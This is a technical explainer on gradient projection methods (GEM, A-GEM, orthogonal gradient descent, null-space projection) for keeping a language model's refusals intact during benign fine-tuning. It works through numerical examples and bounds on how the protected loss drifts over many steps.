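# Does First-Order Gradient Orthogonality Preserve a Behavior over Many Training Steps?

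## What does it mean to remove the part of a gradient that conflicts with a protected objective?

Gradient projection is a way to train a neural network on something new while preserving an existing behavior. At each training step, the developer finds the direction of change that would most damage that behavior and removes the step's component in that direction. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Researchers now also apply it to language models, often to preserve their refusal of harmful requests.

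Fine-tuning a chat model, which means continuing its training on a smaller and more specialized dataset, can weaken its refusal of harmful requests even when the new data has nothing to do with refusing. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems with worked solutions. Accuracy on the problems rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, but the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%, so some of the change was a general decline in refusals that a developer might even welcome.

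The damage depends on the model and the data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after the same mathematics training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on GSM8K in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Seven models' rates of compliance with harmful requests stayed within a few points of where they started, while OLMo-2-13B's rose by 23 to 35 points. Llama-3.1-8B was among the seven, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety degradation in that model after GSM8K training, so the training recipe probably matters too. A developer who can't predict the damage would want a training rule that preserves refusals in every case.

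### Loss, gradient and curvature

A network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Qwen model has about three billion of them. Together they form a long list, θ, which is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A loss is a function that assigns each point a number, where lower is better. For language models, the usual loss is the average, over the tokens of the desired answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token.

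Training reduces the new-task loss, which here is the loss on mathematics solutions. The protected loss, L, is a proxy for the behavior the developer wants to keep. For example, L could be the average loss on refusals to a hundred stored harmful requests. These stored examples are the probe set.

The gradient of a loss at θ is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction. If h is the gradient of the new-task loss, the step is −ηh, where the learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. The developer estimates h from a small batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats with another batch, without using L to choose any of the steps.

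What a step u does to the protected loss follows from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on:

L(θ + u) = L(θ) + g·u + ½uᵀHu + higher terms

Here g is the gradient of the protected loss L, also called the reference gradient. The dot product g·u multiplies each parameter's slope by the distance that parameter moves and adds up the results. The sum is the linear estimate of the change in L, which would be exact if the loss surface were a plane. The term ½uᵀHu corrects for the surface's curvature. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast g changes as the parameters move. Grosse explains in *Taylor Approximations* that the loss curves upward along u if uᵀHu is positive and downward if it is negative. The higher-order terms account for changes in the curvature.

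Halving the length of a step halves the linear term and quarters the second-order term, so for short enough steps the linear term determines whether the loss goes up or down, unless it is zero. The linear term is also much easier to handle. The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, while the Hessian of a three-billion-parameter model would have nine billion billion. Nobody stores such a matrix, but Grosse shows how to compute its product with a single vector using about as much computation as a gradient requires.

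### The projection

Let v = −ηh be the step that ordinary training would take. If v·g is positive, the linear estimate is that v raises the protected loss. The remedy is to subtract some multiple c of the reference gradient, giving u = v − cg, and to choose c so that the linear estimate vanishes. Setting u·g = v·g − c‖g‖² = 0 gives c = v·g/‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The projected step is then

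u = v − (v·g/‖g‖²) g

Two vectors with a zero dot product are at right angles, so this condition is called first-order orthogonality. Of all the steps that meet it, the projected step is the closest to v. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this step is also the best available direction for the new task. The proof splits the new-task gradient into a part along g and a part at right angles to g. An allowed direction has zero dot product with the part along g, so only the other part affects first-order progress, and the fastest descent goes directly against that part. The same argument holds for several reference gradients, where the developer removes the part of v that can be written as a linear combination of them.

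The function 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², used in *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, can serve as a two-dimensional example of a protected loss. It forms a long valley that is nearly flat along x₁ and steep along x₂. At the current parameters (5, 0.5), the loss is 3 and the gradient g is (1, 2). If the proposed step for the new task is v = (0.3, 0.1), then v·g = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and ‖g‖² = 5, so the formula subtracts 0.1 times g and leaves u = (0.2, −0.1). This step is orthogonal to g because u·g = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

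| Step | Linear estimate | Second-order term | Actual change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed, (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.529 |
| Projected, (0.2, −0.1) | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Projected, ten times shorter | 0 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |

Projection removes about 95% of the damage in this case. The remaining 0.024 is all due to curvature, and 0.020 of it comes from the small movement along the steep coordinate. This remainder shrinks with the square of the step length, so a step a tenth as long leaves a hundredth of it but also moves the model only a tenth as far.

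Projection also reduces progress on the new task. If the learning rate is 0.1, the proposed step came from a new-task gradient of (−3, −1). The linear estimate of the fall in new-task loss is 1.0 for the proposed step and 0.5 for the projected one. In general, the fraction of first-order progress that projection removes is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it removes little when they are nearly at right angles and all of it when they are exactly opposed.

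### Always, or only when the step would do harm

The step in the example would raise the protected loss. If the new task's step had been the reverse, (−0.3, −0.1), the linear estimate would have the protected loss falling by 0.5, and it would be less clear that the developer should alter the step.

Under the equality rule, the developer removes the component even when it doesn't conflict with the protected objective, so g·u = 0 at every step. Sun and colleagues use this rule, as did Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. Under the one-sided rule, the developer projects only when v·g is positive. This rule goes back to *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), who wanted later training to be free to improve earlier tasks. The equality rule prevents such improvement, as Hess, Tuytelaars and van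 de Ven (2023) point out in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*. It may still be the better choice for a developer who wants the old behavior preserved and doesn't need it strengthened.

Many papers state the one-sided test with the opposite sign because they compare two gradients, while the text above compares a gradient with a step. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Training steps against the new-task gradient, so this condition is the same as v·g > 0.

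*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-sided rule to the fine-tuning of chat models and reports the cosine between the fine-tuning gradient and the safety gradient. The cosine was −0.16 when all of the fine-tuning data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. On harmless data the two gradients agreed very slightly, so the one-sided rule would have left the step unchanged. The equality rule would have removed a component only 2% as long as the step.

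If the gradients from harmless training are already almost orthogonal to the safety gradient, the component that projection removes may not be what made Qwen and OLMo lose refusals in the mathematics case. The measurement does not settle this, because it gives one figure for each mixture of data, and individual batches may conflict even where that figure is positive. A small cosine can also matter if the gradients are large. Still, the measurement is a reason to look beyond the linear term. After the projection, SafeGrad also adds a multiple of the safety gradient, so its steps lower the protected loss and are not orthogonal to g. Its results are therefore evidence about projection and safety training together.

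### Three meanings of "preserved"

In its weakest sense, "preserved" means that the linear estimate is zero. This follows algebraically from the formula for any loss and any step length, provided that g is the gradient at the current parameters and the actual update is u.

A guarantee that a step won't change the protected loss to first order can be true but barely restrict the step. At a minimum of the protected loss, the gradient is zero, so the linear estimate of the change is zero for every step and the projection has nothing to remove. This is nearly the normal situation for a behavior the model has already learned well. For instance, Yi and colleagues define their protected loss as the divergence between the output probabilities of the model in training and the original model. Before the first step, the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient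 is zero. Any change the first step makes to that loss therefore comes from curvature.

A stronger claim is that the protected loss has the same value after the step as before. This was false in the valley, where the two values differed by 0.024. According to the textbook chapter, if the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the linear estimate over a step of length ε is off by at most (M/2)ε². In the valley, M is 4 and the projected step has a squared length of 0.05, so the limit is 0.1. Yu and colleagues note that when tasks compete during training, the linear estimate can badly understate how much a step harms the other task where curvature is high.

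The developer wants the model to keep refusing what it refused before, including requests that are not in the probe set. Sun and colleagues distinguish this goal from preserving the protected loss. They judge a model by its benchmark scores, but these have no usable gradient, so they instead protect differentiable losses on small reference datasets. They describe their result as a local statement about those losses that does not guarantee the scores will hold.

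The loss can change without the behavior changing, and vice versa. Suppose a model begins its refusals with one particular word and always outputs the most likely word. If the probability of that word drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the loss on it rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.51, but the output stays the same. A further drop to 0.45 raises the loss by less, but may turn the refusal into an answer. The average loss over the probe set could also hold steady while the refusal word stops being the most likely word for some requests and becomes more likely for others.

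Cao and colleagues found that a measurement of a model's activations can stay stable while the model's behavior changes. They fitted a linear classifier to each original model's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A similar classifier applied at the last token before the answer kept a median of 38% of its original separation in the models whose refusals had weakened. The classifier is not a protected loss, so this does not test projection, but it shows that the developer's choice of which stand-in for the behavior to hold fixed can matter a great deal.

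### From one step to a whole training run

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato first required that the loss on stored examples of old tasks be no higher at the end of training on a new task than before it began. They replaced this requirement with a dot-product test at each step, assuming that the loss is locally linear and that the stored examples represent the old tasks. They reasoned that if no single step raises the old loss, there is no need to keep the old model for comparison.

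That inference is sound if every step leaves the loss unchanged. In the valley, the projected step moved the loss from 3 to 3.024 and the gradient from (1, 2) to (1.04, 1.6). The next projection uses the new gradient so that the estimated linear change is zero, now measured from 3.024. The original value of 3 is not in the formula, so nothing in the equality rule pulls the loss back to it. Adding the protected loss to the training objective would supply such a pull. Hess and colleagues note that projection alone changes how training moves through the new-task loss, but not that loss or its minima.

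The projection's guarantee is exact for one infinitesimal step, but fine-tuning takes many finite ones. The default settings of Yi and colleagues (ten passes through 1,000 examples in batches of ten) give 1,000 steps, and larger runs take many thousands. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that very little of the guarantee remains by the end, because constraints of this kind deal only with where training starts, and the parameters keep moving. The guarantee can fail because the steps are finite, the reference gradients are stale, an optimizer such as Adam changes the step after the projection, or the probe set does not represent the behavior.

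## How do GEM, A-GEM and orthogonal gradient descent choose what to protect?

A projection needs at least one reference gradient, and to compute it the developer must choose which function to differentiate, on which stored examples, and at which parameters. The main methods from continual learning differ mostly in these choices. They are meant for training a model on a new task with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on mathematics can treat refusal as the earlier task.

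### One constraint for each old task

Gradient Episodic Memory, or GEM, stores a few examples from every old task and uses them only to restrict the training steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide a fixed memory budget equally among the tasks and keep the last examples of each. They argued that training on the stored examples directly would overfit to them, and that holding the model's predictions on them fixed would rule out any improvement on old tasks. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) notes that some later experiments supported the overfitting claim and others contradicted it.

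At each step, GEM computes the new-task gradient h on the current batch and a reference gradient gₖ for each old task k, all at the current parameters. If no h·gₖ is negative, the step conflicts with no old task, and GEM uses h as it is. Otherwise it replaces h with the closest vector h̃ that meets every constraint:

minimize ½‖h − h̃‖² subject to h̃·gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. It has one unknown per network parameter, or 1,109,240 for one of the networks Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained. Fortunately, an equivalent problem has only one unknown per old task, because the solution always has the form

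h̃ = h + Σ λₖgₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0

and the right values of λₖ are those that make h̃ as short as possible. Adding a multiple of gₖ to the gradient makes the step descend the loss of task k, and λₖ is just large enough to cancel the harm the step would otherwise do. Where a constraint holds with room to spare, λₖ is zero and the step still lowers that task's loss. With a single old task, all of this reduces to the one-sided projection.

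The dot-product test assumes local linearity, "as it happens around small optimization steps", and a memory "representative of the examples from past tasks". Even when both assumptions hold, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato conclude only that a step that passes the test is "unlikely to increase the loss at previous tasks". A smaller learning rate makes the linearity assumption safer but doesn't make the memory more representative. For example, if the stored requests are all about weapons, GEM doesn't directly constrain how the model answers requests about fraud.

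"Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning" also found it useful to add a small constant to each λₖ, which favors steps that improve the old tasks. The resulting step trains the model slightly on the stored examples, so GEM as run in that paper does more than project the gradient.

### One constraint on the average

GEM is expensive because it recomputes a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, made it about a hundred times faster by constraining only the average loss over the old tasks. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, pools the stored examples of all old tasks and draws a random batch from the pool at each step. It then computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, g_ref, at the current parameters. It applies the one-sided projection to h with g_ref as the reference gradient, so if h·g_ref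 is negative, the new gradient is

h̃ = h − (h·g_ref/‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

This takes one extra gradient and a dot product, with no quadratic program to solve.

A-GEM recomputes the reference gradient at each step, but only from a sample of the memory. In one A-GEM experiment, the memory held 250 examples per task and each batch drew 256 examples from it, so by the seventeenth task each old task contributed about 16 examples to a batch. A step orthogonal to one batch's gradient is usually not quite orthogonal to the gradient of the whole memory.

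Averaging causes a more serious problem when old tasks pull in different directions. Suppose that tasks A and B have reference gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict, and their average is (1, 1). Let the new-task gradient be h = (1, 0) and the learning rate 0.1. Then h·g_ref = 1, which is positive, so A-GEM leaves the step alone. GEM checks each task separately and finds that h·g_B = −1. It adds half of g_B to h, which gives h̃ = (0.5, 0.5). The linear estimates of the changes in loss are:

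| Method | Step | Task A | Task B | Average of A and B | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | (−0.1, 0) | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GEM | (−0.05, −0.05) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

A-GEM makes twice as much progress on the new task and does equally well on the average, but it raises the loss on task B. This can happen even when the average does not improve, although *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) says it happens only if the step benefits the old tasks on average. With h = (1, −2), the product h·g_ref is −1, so A-GEM projects and gets h̃ = (1.5, −1.5). In the linear estimate, the loss on task A falls by 0.3 and the loss on task B rises by 0.3, so the average does not change. If the two reference gradients were equal and opposite, their average would be zero and A-GEM would have nothing to project against, whereas GEM would prevent any movement along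 that line.

Chaudhry and colleagues say that GEM protects better against the worst forgetting on any single task, at least on the stored examples, while A-GEM favors average accuracy, because GEM may block a step that would have lowered the average loss. For refusals, the worst case probably matters more. A developer would not accept a model that refuses fraud requests more firmly but has begun to answer requests about weapons. Each category of request could have its own constraint, but h would then violate a constraint more often. Chaudhry and colleagues found that with many old tasks, h violated at least one of GEM's constraints at almost every step, while violations of A-GEM's single constraint leveled off at a much lower rate.

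Neither method accounts for how much damage has already occurred. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, write both updates as a weighted sum of h and the reference gradients. The weight on h is always 1, and the other weights depend only on the gradients. The methods therefore treat an old task whose loss has tripled the same as one whose loss has not changed, if their gradients are the same. One of the alternatives Guo and colleagues propose sets the weight on g_ref to the old loss divided by the new-task loss, and trains only on the memory once the new-task loss is small enough. Unlike projection, this pulls the model back toward the old behavior. It does so by training on old examples, so it is closer to replay than to projection, and its steps are not generally orthogonal to g_ref.

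### Gradients of the outputs, stored once

GEM and A-GEM need the old examples throughout training. Farajtabar and colleagues assume the old data are no longer available once the next task begins, so their method, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), computes its reference gradients in advance and stores them instead of the examples.

OGD also differentiates a different function. A classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A language model does the same with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. For the usual loss, the gradient on one example is

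∇L = Σ (aⱼ − yⱼ) ∇fⱼ

where fⱼ is the logit of class j, aⱼ is its probability, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every factor aⱼ − yⱼ is close to zero. The loss gradient then almost vanishes, even though the output gradients ∇fⱼ may be large. Farajtabar and colleagues conclude that the loss gradient of a well-learned example contains little information about the old task, and they protect the outputs instead.

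The projection formula depends on the direction of g and not on its length, so a tiny reference gradient constrains a step as much as a large one, provided that it is not zero. Well-learned examples get little protection mainly because g is an average over examples. An example whose correct answer has probability 0.99 enters the average with a factor of 0.01 on the correct logit, while one at probability 0.5 enters with a factor of 0.5. The least secure examples therefore mostly determine the direction of g, and the examples that the model handles best have almost no effect on it. At an exact minimum of the average loss, g is zero and there is no direction to protect. OGD stores a separate vector for each example and removes the step's component along all of them, so a well-learned example counts as much as any other.

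Using output gradients also reduces the second-order change in loss. When every factor aⱼ − yⱼ is zero, the change in loss is approximately ½ΔfᵀBΔf, where Δf is the change in the outputs and B is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The loss gradient is then zero, so requiring a step to be orthogonal to it does not limit Δf. A step orthogonal to the gradient of every output makes Δf zero to first order, which removes this second-order term.

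The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train on the first task with no constraint.
2. At the end of the task, choose some of its examples (Farajtabar and colleagues take 200) and compute the gradient of the correct class's logit for each one, at the parameters the task has reached.
3. Subtract from each of these gradients its components along the vectors already in the store, and add what remains to the store. This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It makes the stored vectors orthogonal to one another, so that their components can later come off one at a time.
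4. Train on the next task. At each step, compute h, subtract its component along every stored vector, and move against the remainder.
5. When that task ends, go back to step 2.

Under this equality rule, h becomes zero if it lies entirely in the span of the stored vectors. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) treats this as the correct result because no step is then compatible with the protected behavior.

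Full protection would need a gradient for every class on every example. Farajtabar and colleagues keep only the gradient for the correct class, which saves a great deal of storage and worked slightly better in their tests. But the other classes are then unprotected. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the other two have logits of 1 and 0, a step can leave the first at 5 and raise the second to 6, which makes the model's answer wrong. This problem could be much larger in a language model, where tens of thousands of other tokens might come to score higher than the first word of a refusal. Storage is also a problem in language models, because each stored gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Two hundred gradients take up two hundred times as much space as the model, whereas GEM would store two hundred short texts.

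OGD keeps updates orthogonal to gradients computed at the old parameters, w*, while the model trains at new ones, w. Farajtabar and colleagues justify this by assuming that ∇f(x; w) ≈ ∇f(x; w*), because networks often have more parameters than they need, so parameters that suit both tasks lie "in a close vicinity of the optimum parameter" for the old one. Such parameters may well exist nearby, but the output gradients could still change appreciably on the way to them, depending on the curvature. Farajtabar and colleagues report that large learning rates degrade OGD by breaking the locality assumption, and they suggest storing higher derivatives as a possible improvement.

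The approximation is exact for linear regression. The output is w·x, whose gradient with respect to w is always x, so a stored gradient stays correct as w changes. Peng and colleagues prove that, in this case, OGD finds the best solution for the new task among those that are optimal for the old ones.

Peng and colleagues' result assumes that a single solution suits every task. Suppose instead that the old task requires the output 1 for the input (1, 1), and the new task requires 2 for the same input. The new-task gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), which is also the stored vector, so the projection removes the whole gradient and the model's weights never change. Peng and colleagues count this as a failure because the model cannot learn the new task, but a developer who cares most about the old behavior might call it a success.

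### Protecting the inputs to each layer

The linear case also suggests a way to protect a deep network. Most of a network's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a matrix of weights W. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's response becomes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔW·x

If ΔW·x = 0, the response to x stays exactly the same, however large ΔW is. This holds without a Taylor approximation, so there are no higher-order terms to neglect.

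The valley example from the previous section shows the difference. Take a layer with a single output and the input x = (1, 2), and let the proposed change to its weights be (0.3, 0.1). This would change the response to x by 0.5. Removing the component along x leaves (0.2, −0.1). In the valley, that step still raised the loss by 0.024, because the gradient (1, 2) shifted as the parameters moved. Here (1, 2) is an input that does not depend on this layer's weights, so the response changes by exactly zero. It also stays the same after a thousand such steps, because each step changes it by zero.

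Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, build a method on this fact. After each task they pass a random sample of its examples through the network and collect the inputs that reach each layer. A singular value decomposition then finds a set of orthogonal directions, ranked by how much of the inputs' total squared length lies along each one. For each layer, gradient projection memory, or GPM, stores the smallest set of directions that accounts for a chosen share of this total, often 95% or 99%. If M is the matrix with these directions as its columns, and G is the new-task gradient for the layer's weights, the projected gradient is

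G − GMMᵀ

After each later task, GPM removes the part of the new inputs that the stored directions already cover, then adds directions for the rest. It keeps no raw examples.

*Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces Adam-NSCL, which instead looks for the directions that old inputs do not use and confines training to them. For each layer, it maintains the average of xxᵀ over all the old examples, a matrix whose size does not grow with the number of tasks. The matrix's directions with the smallest singular values are the ones that old inputs use least. Adam-NSCL projects Adam's update onto these directions, whereas Saha and colleagues project the gradient and train with plain gradient descent.

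Averaging can hide an old task in A-GEM, but it does not do so here because opposed inputs reinforce each other. The inputs x and −x cancel in an ordinary average, but both give the same matrix xxᵀ. A rarely used direction can still get a small singular value and lose its protection.

The tenth layer's inputs depend on the nine layers before it, so they could shift during training even if the tenth layer satisfied its own condition. Wang and colleagues prove that they do not shift if every layer satisfies its condition. The first layer's inputs are the raw data, which never change. If ΔW·x = 0 there, the first layer's outputs stay the same, and so do the second layer's inputs. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the final output, and to each training step. The stored directions therefore stay correct throughout training when the condition holds exactly, even though the method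 measures them only once.

In practice the condition holds only approximately. With enough examples, the inputs to a layer usually have some component in every direction, and then few or no changes satisfy ΔW·x = 0 for all of them. Wang and colleagues say that no singular value is guaranteed to be zero, so they accept every direction whose singular value is within a fixed multiple of the smallest, such as 10 or 30. For a network trained on the ImageNet image collection, a multiple of 50 selected directions that held less than 5% of the inputs' total squared length at every layer.

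If GPM's protected directions cover 99% of the inputs' total squared length, the typical input still has up to a tenth of its length outside them. The layer's response changes by ΔW times that leftover part. This change is proportional to ΔW, so the approximation brings back a first-order error, though perhaps a small one. *LibContinual* (2025) describes the null-space projection as strictly avoiding interference with old representations, which is accurate only for an exact null space. Saha and colleagues argue that GPM does not need OGD's locality assumption and can use higher learning rates. That seems right for the part of the input that the stored directions cover, but for the leftover part, a larger total change in the weights means a larger error.

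The two methods also cover only linear layers. For the normalization layers, which rescale activations, Saha and colleagues learn the parameters on the first task and share them with all later tasks. Wang and colleagues let these parameters change but penalize the changes.

Protecting a layer's inputs is stricter than protecting the network's outputs. The gradient of any network output with respect to one layer's weights has the form δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and the vector δ depends on the layers after it. OGD stores this gradient with the δ computed at the time, which goes out of date as the later layers train. The condition ΔW·x = 0 makes the dot product of ΔW with δxᵀ zero for every possible δ. But in a layer with a thousand outputs, this condition imposes a thousand equations per example, while OGD imposes one equation on the whole network per stored gradient.

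It also protects every combination of the old inputs to a layer, including combinations that occur in the new task. Hess and colleagues note that orthogonal methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. This limitation is worrying for language models because mathematics problems and harmful requests share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

*Learning in the Null Space* (2026) develops this idea further by expressing the weight changes only in terms of directions in the approximate null space, so no separate projection is necessary.

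### When nobody has the old data

All of these methods assume that the developer had examples of the old behavior at some point. This is reasonable for refusals, because anyone can write a list of harmful requests, but less so for the general knowledge a language model acquired in pre-training, its initial training on a huge body of text that the developer may never have seen. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes using text generated by the original model as a substitute. The method trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the text, to steer the model toward producing general-purpose material. It replaces the discrete choice of each token with a smooth approximation so that gradients can flow back to the prompt. It then uses the gradient of the loss on the generated text to estimate the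 pre-training gradient. GEM's second assumption is harder to meet here, because the generated text has to represent data that nobody can check it against.

The table below compares the methods by the choices each one makes.

| Method | Fresh or stale | What it projects against | Averaged or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Fresh at every step | Loss gradients | Separate for each old task |
| A-GEM | Fresh, from a random batch | Loss gradient | Averaged over old tasks |
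| OGD | Stale, from the end of each task | Output gradients | Separate for each stored example |
| GPM | Stale, but still correct if ΔW·x = 0 in every layer | Main directions of each layer's old inputs | Pooled over tasks, with separate directions |
| Adam-NSCL | Stale, but still correct if ΔW·x = 0 in every layer | All but the least-used directions of each layer's old inputs | Average of xxᵀ, with separate directions |

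## How far does the protected loss drift when every step is exactly orthogonal to its current gradient?

GEM and A-GEM recompute their reference gradients at every step, which is close to the ideal case for projection. In the ideal case, g is the exact gradient of the whole protected loss at the current parameters, and the developer trains by plain gradient descent, so the parameters move by exactly the projected step u. Under the equality rule, the linear estimate of the change in protected loss is then zero at every step, so any drift comes from the length of the steps.

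Infinitely short steps would cause no drift. The parameters would trace a smooth path, and projection would keep the protected loss's rate of change along it, g·(dθ/dt), at zero. Tanabe (1974) proved in *An Algorithm for the Constrained Maximization in Nonlinear Programming* that a path starting on the surface where the constraints hold never leaves it, for any number of constraints whose gradients are linearly independent.

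### The bound on total drift

Real steps have a length, so curvature contributes to the loss at each one. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, write the change over T steps as an exact sum:

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = Σ gₜ·uₜ + Σ rₜ

Each remainder rₜ is half of a weighted average of uᵀHu along the step, so it also covers the higher-order terms that ½uᵀHu leaves out. When every dot product is zero, only the remainders are left. If the curvature never exceeds β in any direction, no remainder exceeds ½β‖u‖². For T steps of length s, this gives

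drift ≤ ½βTs²

With steps of a fixed length, the bound grows in proportion to their number. Training for longer therefore makes it worse, even though every step meets the constraint. Shorter steps help if the distance stays the same. If the model has to cover a path of total length S to learn the new task, then s = S/T and

drift ≤ βS²/(2T)

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and taking ten times as many steps covers roughly the same path. This reduces the bound on drift to a tenth of its value but requires ten times as much computation.

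For comparison, suppose the model starts at a minimum of the protected loss and takes T unprojected steps in a straight line along which the curvature is β. The gradient is zero at first but grows with distance, so later steps have linear terms as well as curvature terms. Over a total distance S, the loss rises by ½βS², which is T times the bound for projected steps. Over 1,000 steps, the linear terms account for 99.9% of the rise, and making each step orthogonal to its current gradient removes exactly those terms.

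### Going around in circles

The simplest example is the loss L = ½‖θ‖² with two parameters. Its gradient is θ, its curvature is 1 in every direction, and the points of equal loss form circles around the origin. A step orthogonal to the gradient moves along a tangent to the current circle, so it ends outside that circle. If each step is a times as long as the current radius, then by Pythagoras's theorem it multiplies the squared radius, and therefore L, by 1 + a².

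| Relative step length a | Steps | Angle covered | Final L as a multiple of initial L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 100 radians | 2.72 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | About 100 radians | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | About 1,000 radians | About 22,000 |

A hundred radians is nearly sixteen turns around the origin. Taking shorter steps over the same total angle almost eliminates the drift, while taking more steps of the original size makes it enormous.

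The growth compounds because the steps lengthen with the radius. If the radius starts at 1 and every step instead has length 0.01, L rises from 0.5 to 1 over 10,000 steps, an increase of exactly ½βTs². Ma and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that ½βTs² is the best bound possible from β, T and s alone.

A fixed new-task loss would not drive a model around the origin sixteen times. Gradient descent with short enough steps lowers that loss at every step, but the loss can't be much lower each time the model returns to nearly the same place. Training on a fixed loss also slows down as the model approaches the best point it can reach, because the projected gradient shrinks.

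This gives a second bound. If the curvature of the new-task loss is at most 1/η, where η is the learning rate, each projected step lowers that loss by at least ‖u‖²/(2η). The squared step lengths therefore add up to at most 2ηD, where D is the total fall in new-task loss, and so

drift ≤ βηD

This limit does not depend on the number of steps, so a developer who computes every gradient on the whole new-task dataset could train indefinitely without exceeding it, provided that β holds along the whole path. But fine-tuning normally uses small batches, and the gradient of a single batch is usually nonzero even where the average gradient is zero. The steps therefore don't shrink to zero, and the drift can keep growing until the learning rate decays.

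### Why the curvature terms add up

When a behavior is well learned, the protected loss is roughly at a minimum. At a minimum, the loss is flat or curves upward in every direction, so no step has a negative second-order term and the terms can't cancel across steps. Elsewhere, the loss could curve upward along some steps and downward along others, and the terms could largely cancel.

The curvature terms add up even when the proposed steps cancel. In the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², the projected step (0.2, −0.1) moved the model from (5, 0.5) to (5.2, 0.4) and raised the loss from 3 to 3.024. Suppose the next batch proposes the reverse step, (−0.2, 0.1). Without projection, this step would return the model to its starting point and the loss to 3. But its dot product with the new gradient (1.04, 1.6) is −0.048, so the equality rule changes the step to about (−0.186, 0.121), and the loss rises to 3.057.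 Small batches produce a lot of this back-and-forth movement. Under the equality rule, curvature raises the loss in both directions, because the projection removes the part of the return step that would have reversed the first increase.

The one-sided rule would have accepted the reverse step unchanged, since it lowers the protected loss. Such steps can offset much of the loss increase caused by curvature. On the circle with a = 0.01, L would stay constant if the steps pointed inward by just 0.5% of their length on average. The bound ½βTs² still holds under the one-sided rule, and the actual drift may be much smaller or even negative. Whether any loss-lowering steps occur depends on the new task, because the rule allows them but does not require them.

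### Evidence from language models

In ordinary fine-tuning without projection, a curvature term can predict roughly how much a language model forgets. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that long pre-training leaves the gradient of the pre-training loss small. Fine-tuning should then raise that loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the total change in the parameters and H is the Hessian of the loss before fine-tuning. They tested this by fine-tuning models with 60 million parameters on computer code. The formula was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but usually overestimated the rise at larger ones. A drift bound based on the initial curvature may be similarly pessimistic.

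They also pre-trained some models with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that reduces curvature by taking each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In the 60-million-parameter setting with the most pre-training data, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss of these models by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for models pre-trained in the standard way and fine-tuned to the same new-task loss. The models pre-trained with sharpness-aware minimization also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction.

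These results make curvature a plausible cause of much forgetting, but they don't measure how much forgetting would remain with projection. The term ½ΔᵀHΔ is computed from the total displacement Δ. As in the straight-line example, most of it may consist of linear terms from individual steps, which projecting each step against its current gradient would have removed.

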